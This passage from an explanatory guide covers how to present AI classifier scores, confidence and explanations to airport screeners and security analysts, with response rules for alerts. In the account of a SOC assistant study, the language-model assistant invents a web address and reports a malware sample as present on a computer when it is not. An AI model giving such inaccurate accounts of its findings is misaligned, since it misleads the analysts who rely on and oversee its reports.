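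Counts are harder to compare when their denominators differ. The checkpoint's bands are 6 in 20, 2 in 50 and 1 in 239, and if the risks were closer together, few people could rank them at a glance. A poster or training card that shows all the bands should use a common denominator, such as 1,000, which gives 300, 40 and about 4.

Words are quick to read, but people disagree about what they mean. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, describes a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

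US and UK intelligence agencies now fix the meaning of such words. The US scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, and the UK scale is called the Probability Yardstick.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
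| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

The UK scale leaves gaps between its probability ranges so that analysts don't argue over a percentage point. A classifier's scores would regularly fall into these gaps. For example, the scale has no word for a calibrated score of 22%.

Neither scale suits a checkpoint, because most of the terms on both describe probabilities that its alerts never reach. The high band, at 30%, would be "unlikely" on both. The medium band would be "almost no chance" or "remote chance", and the low band would fall below the bottom of the US scale. A screener who read "unlikely" on an alert might well clear the bag, although 30% is 60 times the 0.5% search threshold from the earlier example. "High risk" has the opposite problem, because many people would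 take it to mean that the bag probably holds something. It is safer to name a level by its rank ("level 3 of 3") or by the action the screener should take.

A security display that uses probability words should show the numerical range beside the word on every alert, because defining the words somewhere else is not enough. The UN's climate panel gives its probability words fixed ranges, but Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found that readers in 24 countries took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the range beside the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

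### Why colour needs a second cue

About 1 man in 12 of northern European descent, and 1 woman in 200, has trouble telling some reds from greens. US law requires airport screeners to be able to perceive every colour on their monitors, but a guard or SOC analyst may never have had a colour vision test. Colour also disappears when somebody prints an alert in black and white. The international guidelines for accessible websites therefore forbid using colour as the only visual way to convey information. An alert can also use a word, a shape or a fixed position on the screen to give the same information to operators who can't see the colour.

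People with perfect colour vision can misread colours too. X-ray machines commonly show organic material in orange, metal in blue and mixtures in green, so an orange warning frame may look like part of the picture. Green is a particular problem. In the experiment by Meyers and colleagues, a green border meant that the machine's confidence in its label was at least 80%, and a yellow border meant that it was lower. That scheme works for sorting pictures of cats and dogs, but on a baggage scanner it would put a green frame around an object labelled as a bomb with high confidence.

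A colour should therefore stand for only one thing. If red means "likely threat", uncertainty needs a different mark, such as a dashed outline. Using only two colours also hides differences between scores that share a colour. The border in Meyers and colleagues' display was the same yellow at 51% and 79%, but green at 80%.

### A high rank can go with a low probability

Many security tools show how a case ranks among others, which is easy to mistake for a probability. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) publishes both for publicly known software flaws. It uses machine learning to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. It also gives each flaw a percentile, the share of all scored flaws with the same or a lower probability.

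Empirical Security (2026), the company that announced the system's fifth version, says attackers have ever exploited only about 1 in 40 of the more than 318,000 published flaws. Because so many probabilities are close to zero, a flaw with a low one can rank very high. Romanosky and Jacobs report in *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning* that a flaw with a 10% probability was at about the 88th percentile in March 2022. On 9 September 2026, a flaw in the database software Milvus was at the 98.4th percentile with a probability of 37%, according to CIRCL's *Milvus Allows Unauthenticated Access to Restful API on Metrics Port* (2026). It ranked above nearly all other flaws, although the model gave it a less than even chance of being exploited that month.

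In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ranked 38,368 flaws published in 2025 by their EPSS probability 30 days after publication. Over the next 180 days, 16 (0.83%) of the 1,919 flaws in the top 5% entered the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, compared with 40 (0.10%) of all the flaws. The top-ranked flaws were eight times as likely as average to enter the catalogue, but more than 99% of them did not. The true shares of exploited flaws were presumably higher, because the catalogue does not list every exploited flaw.

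A high rank can still matter when the probability is low. One flaw in the study had a probability of only 3.5% a week after publication, but that was enough to put it in the top 5%. Its probability had risen to 64% by day 30, and it entered the catalogue less than three months after publication.

Even specialists can confuse the two numbers. CrowdStrike's guide to EPSS describes flaws between the 90th and 100th percentiles as "extremely likely to be exploited", but by Romanosky and Jacobs's figures, a flaw at the 92nd percentile had about a 15% probability of exploitation. The same mistake would be worse at the checkpoint. The 309 alerts are the top 3.1% of bags, so even the lowest-scoring alert is at about the 97th percentile, although only 1 in 239 alerts in its band is real.

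Romanosky and Jacobs recommend showing the probability first and the rank beside it, as in "15.3% (92nd)". The rank helps a team decide what to look at next. The team needs the probability for the cost formula or for adding up exposure, because percentiles can't be used in these calculations. For example, if a laptop has 20 flaws, each with an independent 3.5% probability of being exploited somewhere this month, the probability that attackers will exploit at least one of them is 1 − 0.965²⁰, or about 51%.

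A rule based on percentiles also produces the same amount of urgent work however dangerous the month is. *EPSS Quantile Binning as an SSVC Amplifier*, by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, gives an example that raises the priority of every flaw above the median. This could move half of all flaws up the queue, and CERT/CC warns that it is too aggressive to copy.

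Even when a score is a genuine probability, the display needs to state clearly which event it refers to. CERT/CC has criticised EPSS's one-line description, the "probability that a software vulnerability will be exploited in the wild", as oversimplified and misleading. A reader might take it for the chance of an attack on their own network, which EPSS does not estimate. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS also does not account for an organisation's own defences or the damage an attack would do.

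Composite scores are even harder to interpret. Microsoft's exposure score for devices runs from 0 to 100 and combines EPSS, severity, and the device's importance and exposure. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender Vulnerability Management gets a smarter exposure score* (2026) reports that Microsoft changed the formula but kept the bands at 0–29, 30–69 and 70–100. A device could therefore move from medium to high although nothing about it had changed. The screen should make clear that a score of 70 is neither a 70% probability nor the 70th percentile.

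### What people do with confidence scores

Experiments, mostly in tasks far from security, suggest that seeing an AI's confidence can improve people's decisions. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. The AI's suggestions were right 77.5% of the time. When a suggestion was wrong, people who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 94 of 203 cases. The 18 people who later saw the AI's confidence gave significantly more accurate answers (p = 0.004), although their trust in the AI did not rise. The display also showed them their own confidence, so seeing the AI's confidence may not account for all of the improvement.

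Displaying a classifier's confidence can direct operators' attention to its errors only if it is less confident when it is wrong. Meyers and colleagues gave 130 online participants ten rounds of 15 cat and dog pictures that a classifier had already labelled, with coloured borders showing its confidence. Participants had 15 seconds per round to correct about three wrong labels, and lost 25 cents of a $10 bonus for each error that remained. Compared with people who had an overconfident classifier, people with a better-calibrated one mentioned more than four times as often that it was accurate when confident. One of them described losing bonus money until they decided to check only the yellow-bordered pictures. People with the overconfident classifier more often described checking every picture by hand.

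These differences are in what people wrote and don't show whether they performed better, though Meyers and colleagues cite related experiments in which a calibrated classifier led to better performance or faster decisions. Their own participants learned their results after every round, so they could find out whether the borders helped. A screener who clears a bag normally gets no such feedback and could follow an overconfident display for years.

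Without good feedback, people may not notice that an AI's confidence scores are miscalibrated. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*, found that miscalibrated confidence made people's decisions worse and that they had difficulty detecting it. Telling them about the miscalibration helped them detect it, but they then trusted the AI too little and their decisions did not improve, so a warning label is a poor substitute for correcting the scores.

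Conformal sets, the lists of possible labels described earlier, have had mixed results. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) found that people were more accurate with sets whose length varied with the machine's uncertainty than with fixed-length lists with the same coverage. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found that for easy pictures the sets were no better than showing the machine's top guess or guesses, and sometimes worse. They did have some advantage for pictures unlike the training data, especially when the sets were short.

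In these experiments, people chose among many labels. A screener mainly has to decide whether to search a bag, and a set of labels is poorly suited to that decision. With the cutoff of 0.20 from the earlier example, a bag that scores 0.78 for harmless and 0.21 for knife gets the set "harmless or knife", and so does a bag with those scores reversed. Hullman and colleagues point out that people have to invent their own way of choosing between the labels.

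One remedy is to make people choose from the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) found in a study of 2,751 people that this worked better than letting them choose an answer outside it. The restriction would be dangerous at a checkpoint, because a screener who recognised a threat that the classifier was not trained to detect would have no way to report it. A set might still help a SOC analyst decide which explanations of an alert to investigate first.

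None of these studies used professional security staff or threats as rare as those at a checkpoint. Their results suggest that operators can use the classifier's confidence to direct their attention, provided it is accurate. How much that would improve real screening is unknown.

### When the system has no good estimate

Ambiguous images and unfamiliar objects need different responses even when they get the same score, so the display should have a separate state for each. A bag marked "Image too poor" needs another X-ray, perhaps after the operator takes out the laptop, while one marked "Unfamiliar item" needs a person to identify the object. Both states should replace the percentage, since the usual rate for the score band no longer applies. If the bag also scored above the threshold, the alert should stay.

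Most importantly, a bag without an estimate must never look the same on screen as a bag the machine found harmless. If the screen is blank for both, a smuggler can get an item past the machine by wrapping it in dense material. For the same reason, the system should have to pass a bag to somebody whenever it declines to give a result.

Abstaining takes staff time and can make the system look more accurate than it is. A check that marks the most unusual 1% of bags as unfamiliar would add about 100 cases a day to the checkpoint's 309 alerts, minus any bags that had already triggered an alert. If one of them was the bag with a prohibited item that the classifier would otherwise have missed, the supplier could claim a hit rate of 100% on the bags it scored. A fair comparison of products therefore needs to include how often each one abstains and how many threats are among those cases.

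Ranges are another way to show uncertainty, but they belong on an operator's screen only if the operator has time to act on them. An analyst deciding whether to isolate a server, for example, might have time to gather more evidence first. A screener with five seconds has no use for the high band's range of 15% to 52%, because the bag merits a search at either end. The low band's range could change the decision, but only the manager who sets the rule for that band needs to see it.

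### Rewriting "Threat 92%"

Suppose the checkpoint's software shows "Threat 92%" in red letters for a bag in the high band. The 92% might be the machine's confidence that the object is a knife rather than another prohibited item, or a number on the supplier's own scale. It is not the probability that the bag holds a prohibited item, which is about 30%. A better alert would be:

> ▲▲▲ Search this bag
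>
> Possible prohibited item in the marked area
>
> Level 3 of 3: about 6 in 20 alerts like this are real

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Search this bag" comes first | The screener has a few seconds, and the right action is the same for every bag in the band |
| "Possible prohibited item" replaces "Threat" | The alert names the event that the probability refers to and does not present it as a fact |
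| "About 6 in 20 alerts like this are real" replaces "92%" | The figure comes from local search results and makes clear what it is a share of |
| "Level 3 of 3" appears instead of "high risk" | The screener can see the order of the bands without taking "high" to mean "probable" |
| Three triangles accompany the red | The level remains visible to a screener who cannot distinguish the colour |

The screen leaves out the hit rate, the percentile and the plausible range because none of them would change what the screener does with this bag. The count needs regular updating because it comes from a single day's 20 alerts, and after a month of searches the checkpoint would have about 600.

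Showing the count may make screeners search less thoroughly, because every alert would remind them that 14 of every 20 searches will find nothing. But screeners will discover this for themselves within a week, and if the screen kept showing 92%, they would then learn to ignore its numbers. Putting the instruction above the count is a compromise that the checkpoint should test.

If the same bag contained something unlike anything in the training data, the alert would keep its instruction but drop the level and the count:

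> ◇ Search this bag
>
> Unfamiliar item in the marked area
>
> The system has no reliable estimate for this image

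## Showing the evidence, and when to reveal the machine's answer

The rewritten alert gives a figure, "about 6 in 20", and marks an area of the X-ray image. A screener can't check the figure on the spot, but may see from the marked area that the object is a comb. A system can offer more evidence that the operator can check, such as video, log entries or past cases. It can also withhold its answer until the operator has formed an opinion.

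### Evidence and explanations of the model

Evidence is material about the case itself that an operator can use to find out that the classifier is wrong, whereas an explanation of the model describes how the classifier reached its score. If a classifier flags a PDF file as malware, the script inside the file is evidence, because an analyst can read it and see what it would do. A chart showing that "number of scripts" contributed most to the score describes only the model, and it could be accurate even if the script only adds up an invoice.

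| What accompanies the score | What the operator can check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Marked region of an image | Whether the object there looks like a threat | It can draw attention away from a threat elsewhere in the bag |
| Short video | Whether the object still looks like a gun from other angles | The clip may end before the object is clearly visible |
| Raw log entries | What happened, when and on which computer | The selection may omit the entry that gives the innocent reason |
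| Similar past cases | How those cases ended, and whether they really resemble this one | The earlier verdicts may be wrong or out of date |
| Contributing features | Whether the features are present, if the screen links to them | A feature can raise the score without indicating a threat in this case |
| Written rationale | Any fact in it that links to a source | Fluent text can contain invented facts |

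A heat map of an X-ray image shows which parts of the image most affected the classifier's score. Screeners can easily mistake it for a mark showing where a threat is. If most bombs in the training images were inside laptops, the map might highlight any laptop, and the screener could not tell from the highlighting whether this one holds a bomb.

### What analysts do with explanations

Analysts often have little idea what a score means. For *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) watched six US Navy analysts use two tools for 75 minutes each during staged attacks on a simulated network. One tool scored files from 1 to 10 for malware and added a confidence level, which was always 100%. One analyst noticed this and asked why anyone should trust the score.

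The other tool scored how unusual network traffic was. The researchers had explained these scores beforehand, but only one of the six analysts later said they understood how the tool calculated them. One analyst chose a cut-off score and investigated everything above it unless the amount of data was small. Another looked mainly at which addresses were involved. When analysts using this tool concluded that something was malicious, they were wrong 57% of the time on average, compared with 28% with the malware detector. The tools did different jobs, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of misunderstanding the scores.

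Security staff say they would welcome explanations of a classifier's scores. In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about four kinds of explanation: the most important features, the model's confidence, similar examples, and the history of the flagged object. Each kind appealed to 14 to 16 of them. Ten wanted to use explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted to use them to understand the attack. Nobody expected a confidence figure to help them understand the attack. Similar examples could serve both purposes, though one interviewee wanted them limited to roughly the last 90 to 120 days because old attacks are a poor guide to current ones. Some feared that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Slides by Mink and colleagues show that only two of the 18 were security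 analysts and seven were managers, so the interviews are weak evidence about what analysts would use every day.

In one live trial, analysts rarely used the explanations they were given. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, added a chart of contributing features to a malware classifier already used by a team of 11 analysts. Over the next 43 days, the team escalated eight of the classifier's alerts and opened the chart for two of them. In the 36 days before, they had opened an older explanation for two of nine escalated alerts. This may be partly because the chart was in a collapsed menu in a separate program and some analysts had missed the training. But the researchers concluded that the analysts had little use for the model's reasoning, because they could examine the suspicious file itself and had other data at hand. The people who maintained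 the model were more interested, since their job was to find and correct its mistakes.

The most favourable result for explanations comes from a simulation in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025). Twelve security analysts and 12 students each sorted 16 alerts, four with each style of explanation.

| Style | What accompanied the AI's recommendation | Correct decisions | Average time | Workload (0–100) |
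|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A bar or colour scale | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Written rationale | Two or three sentences | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Hybrid | A confidence bar, with a rationale on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

The last two styles led to significantly more correct decisions than the first two. But every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any style was better than no explanation. Each percentage is based on only 96 decisions, and Rajhans does not report how often the AI was right or how often people followed it when it was wrong. The "trust calibration" score rose from 54 for confidence alone to 78 for the hybrid, but it comes from a questionnaire about trust, so a higher score could mean that people trusted the AI too much.

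The counterfactual explanations also contained evidence. According to one example, the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats, which an analyst can check. The better results may therefore have come from the extra facts rather than from how the screen presented them.

### An assistant that showed its sources

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an AI assistant they built for a university's SOC, where two of them worked as analysts. A language model looked up the addresses, devices and log entries behind an alert, then drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between April and July 2026, but three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

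At first, the assistant described the results of its lookups in words. Analysts would not accept these descriptions even when they were correct, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The team then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted. Because the language model could write false text but could not produce an image, analysts could see at a glance that a result was real. The assistant's share of all tickets rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four, and analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of 105 reports. The screenshots may not account for all of the increase, since only three tickets date from before the change and the analysts were also learning to write their own instructions for the assistant.

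Analysts used the assistant's findings more often than they agreed with its verdicts. They reused text from 98 of the 108 drafts (91%) but agreed with only 72 of the verdicts (67%). Most of the disagreements were over the 40 alerts that the assistant called uncertain, 26 of which analysts closed as benign. Fifteen of those 26 concerned a tunnelling service that students at the university commonly run on their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the assistant had no way to look it up. A record of how earlier alerts of this kind were resolved would have helped the assistant and any new analyst.

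Screenshots prove that a lookup took place, but not that it was relevant. One alert mentioned a malware sample only as background, but the assistant looked it up and reported it as though it were on the computer in question. A screenshot of that page would have been genuine even though the report was wrong. In another case, the assistant invented a web address, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts remained vigilant, but one discovery doesn't show how many other inventions went unnoticed.

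The published counts also imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts. Either every verdict was correct or the analysts missed some real attacks, but nobody independently re-examined the tickets. The analysts read the assistant's verdict before reaching their own, which may have made any mistakes harder to notice.

### How a label shifts a judgement

Even a two-word label can affect what people think they see. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed 376 volunteers 12 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. They excluded 33 volunteers who failed a simple check with celebrity faces. Some volunteers saw only the photographs, while others also saw the label "same person" or "different people" beside each pair and believed it came from a computer or another person. Each pair was labelled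 "same person" for about half of this second group and "different people" for the rest, so the labels contained no information.

| Label | Same-person pairs judged "same" | Different-person pairs judged "same" | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 |

The differences in d′ are within the margin of error, so the labels seem to have changed how much resemblance people required before answering "same", rather than how well they could tell faces apart. Labels from a person and a computer had almost identical effects, although more volunteers distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%). A check by a second person, which some laws require, is therefore not independent if the reviewer has already seen a colleague's answer.

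Leaning towards a machine's answer is sensible if the machine is usually right. Suppose it is right with probability a, its mistakes are unrelated to the operator's, and both kinds of pair are equally common. The ideal distance between the operator's thresholds for the two labels, in standard deviations, is then

shift = 2 × ln(a ÷ (1 − a)) ÷ d′

For a machine that is right 90% of the time and a person with a d′ of 1.3, the ideal shift is 3.4. The volunteers shifted by only 0.22, which would suit a machine that is right about 54% of the time. Any shift was a mistake here because the labels were random, but the same shift with an accurate machine would mean that people were relying on it far too little.

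The formula also predicts that people should rely more on the machine when they can see less. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 150 people and added digital face masks to some of the photographs. With masks, d′ fell from about 1.7 to 0.9 and the shift grew from 0.21 to 0.45. By the formula, the drop in d′ alone would justify a shift 1.8 times as large, which accounts for most of the increase. More worryingly, people were just as confident when the faces were masked, although their accuracy fell from about 80% to 67%.

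In a second experiment with 497 people, also with masks, Barragan and colleagues stated how accurate the computer was supposed to be. The shift was 0.16 for people who read that the computer was right 65% of the time and 0.25 for those who read 95%. Both shifts are smaller than the earlier 0.45, so stating an accuracy seems to weaken the influence of the labels, though the two experiments used different volunteers.

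### Answering before the machine

One way to protect an operator's judgement is to ask for it before showing the machine's answer. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested this order with 129 people recruited online. Participants saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and answered "same" or "different" after the faces disappeared. They then saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. The figures for accuracy before advice are derived from the published averages.

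| Time to view the faces | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 points |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 points |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 points |

Advice helped most when people had the least time, but accuracy stayed well below 92.3%. Wrong advice lowered accuracy on the affected pairs by 31% of its initial level in the 10-second condition and by about 45% in the other two. This difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two mistakes per condition, which is too few to tell whether time pressure makes people accept more wrong advice.

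A rough estimate from the published counts is that when the system's answer differed from theirs, people switched about half the time if the system was right and about 40% of the time if it was wrong. They relied mainly on their own confidence. People who had been guessing switched to the system's answer on about 30% of pairs, while those who had been "definitely" sure switched on only 7%. These shares were almost the same whether the advice was right or wrong. But people who were "definitely" sure had been right only 74% of the time, so they too would have done better to follow the system.

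Half of the pairs in that experiment showed different people, whereas impostors are rare at a real border. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) used 160 pairs, of which only 16 showed different people. Participants judged each pair without help and then again with help from a real system, which was right about all 160. They knew the system had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. One group of 54 saw the system's similarity score, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

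The system's help raised d′ by about the same amount whether or not people saw its scores. Nobody reached 100%, although anyone could have by copying the system's answers. The group that saw answers without scores leaned more towards "match", which made them more likely to accept an impostor, so Mueller and colleagues recommend showing the score. But a third group of 111 people, who had no help from the system, leaned about as far towards "match" as the group without scores. The rarity of impostors probably caused most of the bias, and the scores partly corrected it.

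The two groups with a system differed in the same way even in the answers they gave before seeing its output. Both groups saw the same faces, but the system's output on earlier pairs had already affected how they judged later ones. Asking operators to answer first therefore makes their answers less dependent on the machine, but not fully independent.

### Confidence and staged explanations

A machine's answer also changes how sure people are. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the share of "definitely" answers rose from 34% before advice to 44% after it. The extra confidence was reasonable, because the accuracy of those answers rose from 74% to 87%. In the experiment by Mueller and colleagues, seeing a similarity score changed people's confidence most when the score was far from the system's threshold. Seeing only "match" or "mismatch" changed it by about the same amount for every pair,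 including those that were difficult for the system.

Li, Yang and colleagues found in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) that people's confidence moved towards an AI's stated confidence, and that this shift could persist after the AI was gone. The shift happened less when people learned immediately whether each decision was correct, but screeners seldom get that feedback.

The system can also reveal its explanation in stages. People often opened the optional rationale in the simulation by Rajhans, but analysts mostly ignored the optional chart in the live trial by Nyre-Yu and colleagues. Participants in a simulation have little else to do, so their clicks are a poor guide to behaviour during a busy shift. Anything an operator must see before deciding should be on the first screen.

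When an analyst has a few minutes per case, a sensible sequence would be to show the evidence, ask for a provisional verdict, reveal the machine's verdict, and offer an explanation if the two disagree. The assistant described by Banstola and colleagues could do this by hiding its verdict until the analyst had read the screenshots, and it would still save the analyst the time spent on lookups. None of the experiments described here compared this sequence with showing everything at once, so a SOC should first try it on a sample of alerts.

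### Three workflows

A screener could work with the classifier at the checkpoint in three ways. In this example, viewing an image takes 5 seconds and recording an answer takes one more.

| Workflow | What happens | Extra time per day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine first | The alert appears together with the image | None | The screener never forms an opinion without the machine's answer |
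| Operator first | The screener records an answer, sees any alert and may then change the answer | About 3.2 hours | The screener can still reject good advice or accept bad advice |
| Independent judgements | The screener records an answer without seeing any alert, and a fixed rule decides whether to search the bag | About 2.8 hours | The rule ignores anything the screener knows but cannot record |

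Recording 10,000 answers takes 2.8 hours. Rechecking the bags that only the machine flagged takes the other 24 minutes. That is about 287 bags a day if screeners working alone flag 80% of prohibited items and 5% of harmless bags.

When the screener and the machine judge a bag independently, the rule for combining their judgements matters a great deal. The next table assumes that their mistakes are unrelated and that a miss is as bad as 200 needless searches. In the last row, screeners can also mark a bag as "sure", and do so for 50% of prohibited items and 0.5% of harmless bags.

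| Search the bag if | Prohibited items found, out of 10 | Needless searches | Total cost, in needless searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine flags it | 9 | 300 | 500 |
| The screener flags it | 8 | 500 | 900 |
| Either flags it | 9.8 | 784 | 824 |
| Both flag it | 7.2 | 15 | 575 |
| The machine flags it or the screener is sure | 9.5 | 348 | 448 |

With this weighting of missed bombs against needless searches, combining yes-or-no answers from the screener and the machine is worse than following the machine alone. Asking screeners how sure they are makes their answers useful. If missing a bomb is as bad as 100,000 needless searches, searching every bag flagged by either the screener or the machine is by far the best of these rules.

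In practice, screeners and machines often make mistakes on the same bags, because a badly packed bag is hard for both. The last rule does better than following the machine alone only if screeners are sure about at least a quarter of the items that the machine misses. Edakoth and colleagues showed that in face recognition, the false matches that survive a strict threshold are also the ones that people find hardest to reject. Barragan and colleagues cite research in which averaging people's independent judgements with an algorithm's improved accuracy. They suspect that the people helped mainly by recognising true matches that the algorithm had missed, rather than by catching its false matches.

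Operator-first review is practical when a person examines every case anyway. Passport control is a good candidate, since Hua and colleagues cite target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger and people typically take 5 or 6 seconds to compare two faces. It is impractical in several other situations:

- **The machine chooses what the operator sees.** An officer who receives a live facial recognition alert already knows that the software found a match. The same is true of a guard reviewing a weapon alert, or a screener under automatic clearance. The screen can hide the score, but a truly blind judgement would require mixing in cases that the machine had not flagged.
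- **There are too many cases.** A SOC with 24,000 alerts a day needs the machine to decide which ones an analyst should open.
- **A few seconds matter.** A wanted person may walk away while an officer records a first answer. If a camera may have spotted a gun, the reviewer should see the marked area at once.
- **The operator can't judge the evidence unaided.** A first answer is of little value if the threat is a faint pattern spread across thousands of log entries.

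In these situations, the organisation can still use operator-first review on a small sample of cases, mixed with unflagged ones, to measure how well its staff judge without help.

### When the machine is better than its reviewer

The face-matching experiments support an objection to human review. If a system is right 92.3% of the time and people using it are right 78.9% of the time, then on accuracy alone they should not be allowed to overrule it. By a rough calculation from the counts published by Hua and colleagues, people who kept their own answer against the system's advice were right only about one time in eight.

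But those participants had only the same two faces to go on, and they could no longer see them. Real operators often have information that the machine lacks. The university's analysts knew that students ran tunnelling services, and an officer may see that the person who triggered a match is obviously twenty years too young. A system's measured accuracy also applies only to cases like those it was tested on, so somebody has to be able to step in when a new kind of case appears.

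This reply justifies overruling the machine because of a specific fact, but not because of a general feeling that it is wrong. At the checkpoint, a bag that triggers an alert has a 2.9% chance of containing a prohibited item. If a screener with the hit rate and false alarm rate assumed above sees nothing suspicious in the image, the chance falls to about 0.6%, which is still above the 0.5% search threshold. Seeing nothing suspicious is therefore not enough reason to clear the bag, but recognizing the marked object as a belt buckle may be.

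## Linking each risk band to a response

The screener learns from the rewritten alert that the bag needs a search, but also has to know who does the search, how soon, and what happens to the bag if everyone at the search table is busy. People who have to work this out during a rush will reach different answers, so the checkpoint needs a response rule, a written decision about what follows each kind of alert.

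### The parts of a response rule

The response rule for each risk band specifies the first action, a time limit for starting it, who decides the outcome, whom to inform, what stops the response, and what happens if nobody answers. The table lists these details for the checkpoint's three bands, using the 0.5% search threshold from the earlier example, and for bags the system marks as unfamiliar. The time limits are illustrative.

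| | High band | Medium band | Low band | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | Search the bag by hand | Search the bag by hand, after any high-band bags | X-ray the bag from another angle and look again | X-ray the bag from another angle and try to identify the object |
| Start within | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Who decides | The searcher | The searcher | A second screener | A second screener |
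| Whom to inform | The lane supervisor, for information only | Nobody | Nobody | The team that maintains the classifier, in a daily list |
| What stops the response | A complete search that finds nothing | A complete search that finds nothing | The second screener recognises the marked object as harmless and sees nothing else suspicious | The same as for the low band; if nobody can identify the object, staff search the bag |
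| If nobody answers | The bag stays put, and the supervisor assigns a searcher | The bag stays put, and the supervisor assigns a searcher | The bag stays put, and the image goes to another lane | The bag stays put, and the image goes to another lane |

If an unfamiliar bag also scores in the high or medium band, staff do the search set for that band. If anyone suspects a bomb, the table no longer applies. Staff stop touching the bag, and the supervisor clears the area and calls specialists.

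A bag stays at the checkpoint until someone has dealt with it. Holding a harmless bag for ten minutes annoys its owner, but if a timer released bags automatically, it would be easiest to get a knife through during the busiest hour of the day. A camera alert about a gun needs a different default, because nobody can hold the suspect in place until a reviewer is free. An unanswered gun alert might go to a second reviewer after 20 seconds and then to the police, marked "nobody has reviewed this image".

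Time limits can be met only with enough staff. About 100 unfamiliar bags a day would take half a minute each, plus a search for one in ten, adding 100 minutes to the 590 that the three bands already take. If a quarter of the day's work arrives within two hours, one person would be nearly an hour behind by the end of that period. Two people could keep up. A standard queueing approximation gives an average wait of about two minutes, or about half a minute for high-band bags if those always go first.

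### From the screen to the search table

Airports call this process alarm resolution, and it normally has several stages. The screener first inspects the marked area on the screen by enlarging it, changing the contrast or, on a CT scanner, rotating the three-dimensional image. Screeners clear many alerts at this stage because they can see, for example, that a suspected knife is the hinge of an umbrella.

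If the image is inconclusive, the bag goes to a search table out of its owner's reach. The searcher should see the same image with the same marked area, because a searcher told only to "check this bag" may stop at the first odd object. The searcher may swab the bag and some of its contents, and a machine tests the swab for traces of explosives. Then the searcher opens the bag, finds the marked object and takes it out. A second X-ray of the bag without the object shows whether the object was hiding anything. Checked baggage follows a similar sequence, except that the officer who inspects the image often sits in a separate room and conveyor belts carry unresolved bags to a search area.

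Each stage can rule out only the threats it tests for. A clean swab is evidence against a bomb but not against a knife, and a harmless explanation for the marked object does not clear the rest of the bag. The risk band determines which stage can end the inspection. A low-band bag can leave after a second look at the screen, but a high-band bag has to go through the hand search, because the experiments with hidden bombs showed how often screeners dismiss correct alerts.

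### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

A bag can be held while people decide what to do with it, but several people start responding to a gun alert at once. If someone then decides that the alert is false, that person has to stop all the responders. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025, nobody managed to stop everyone responding to a false gun alert.

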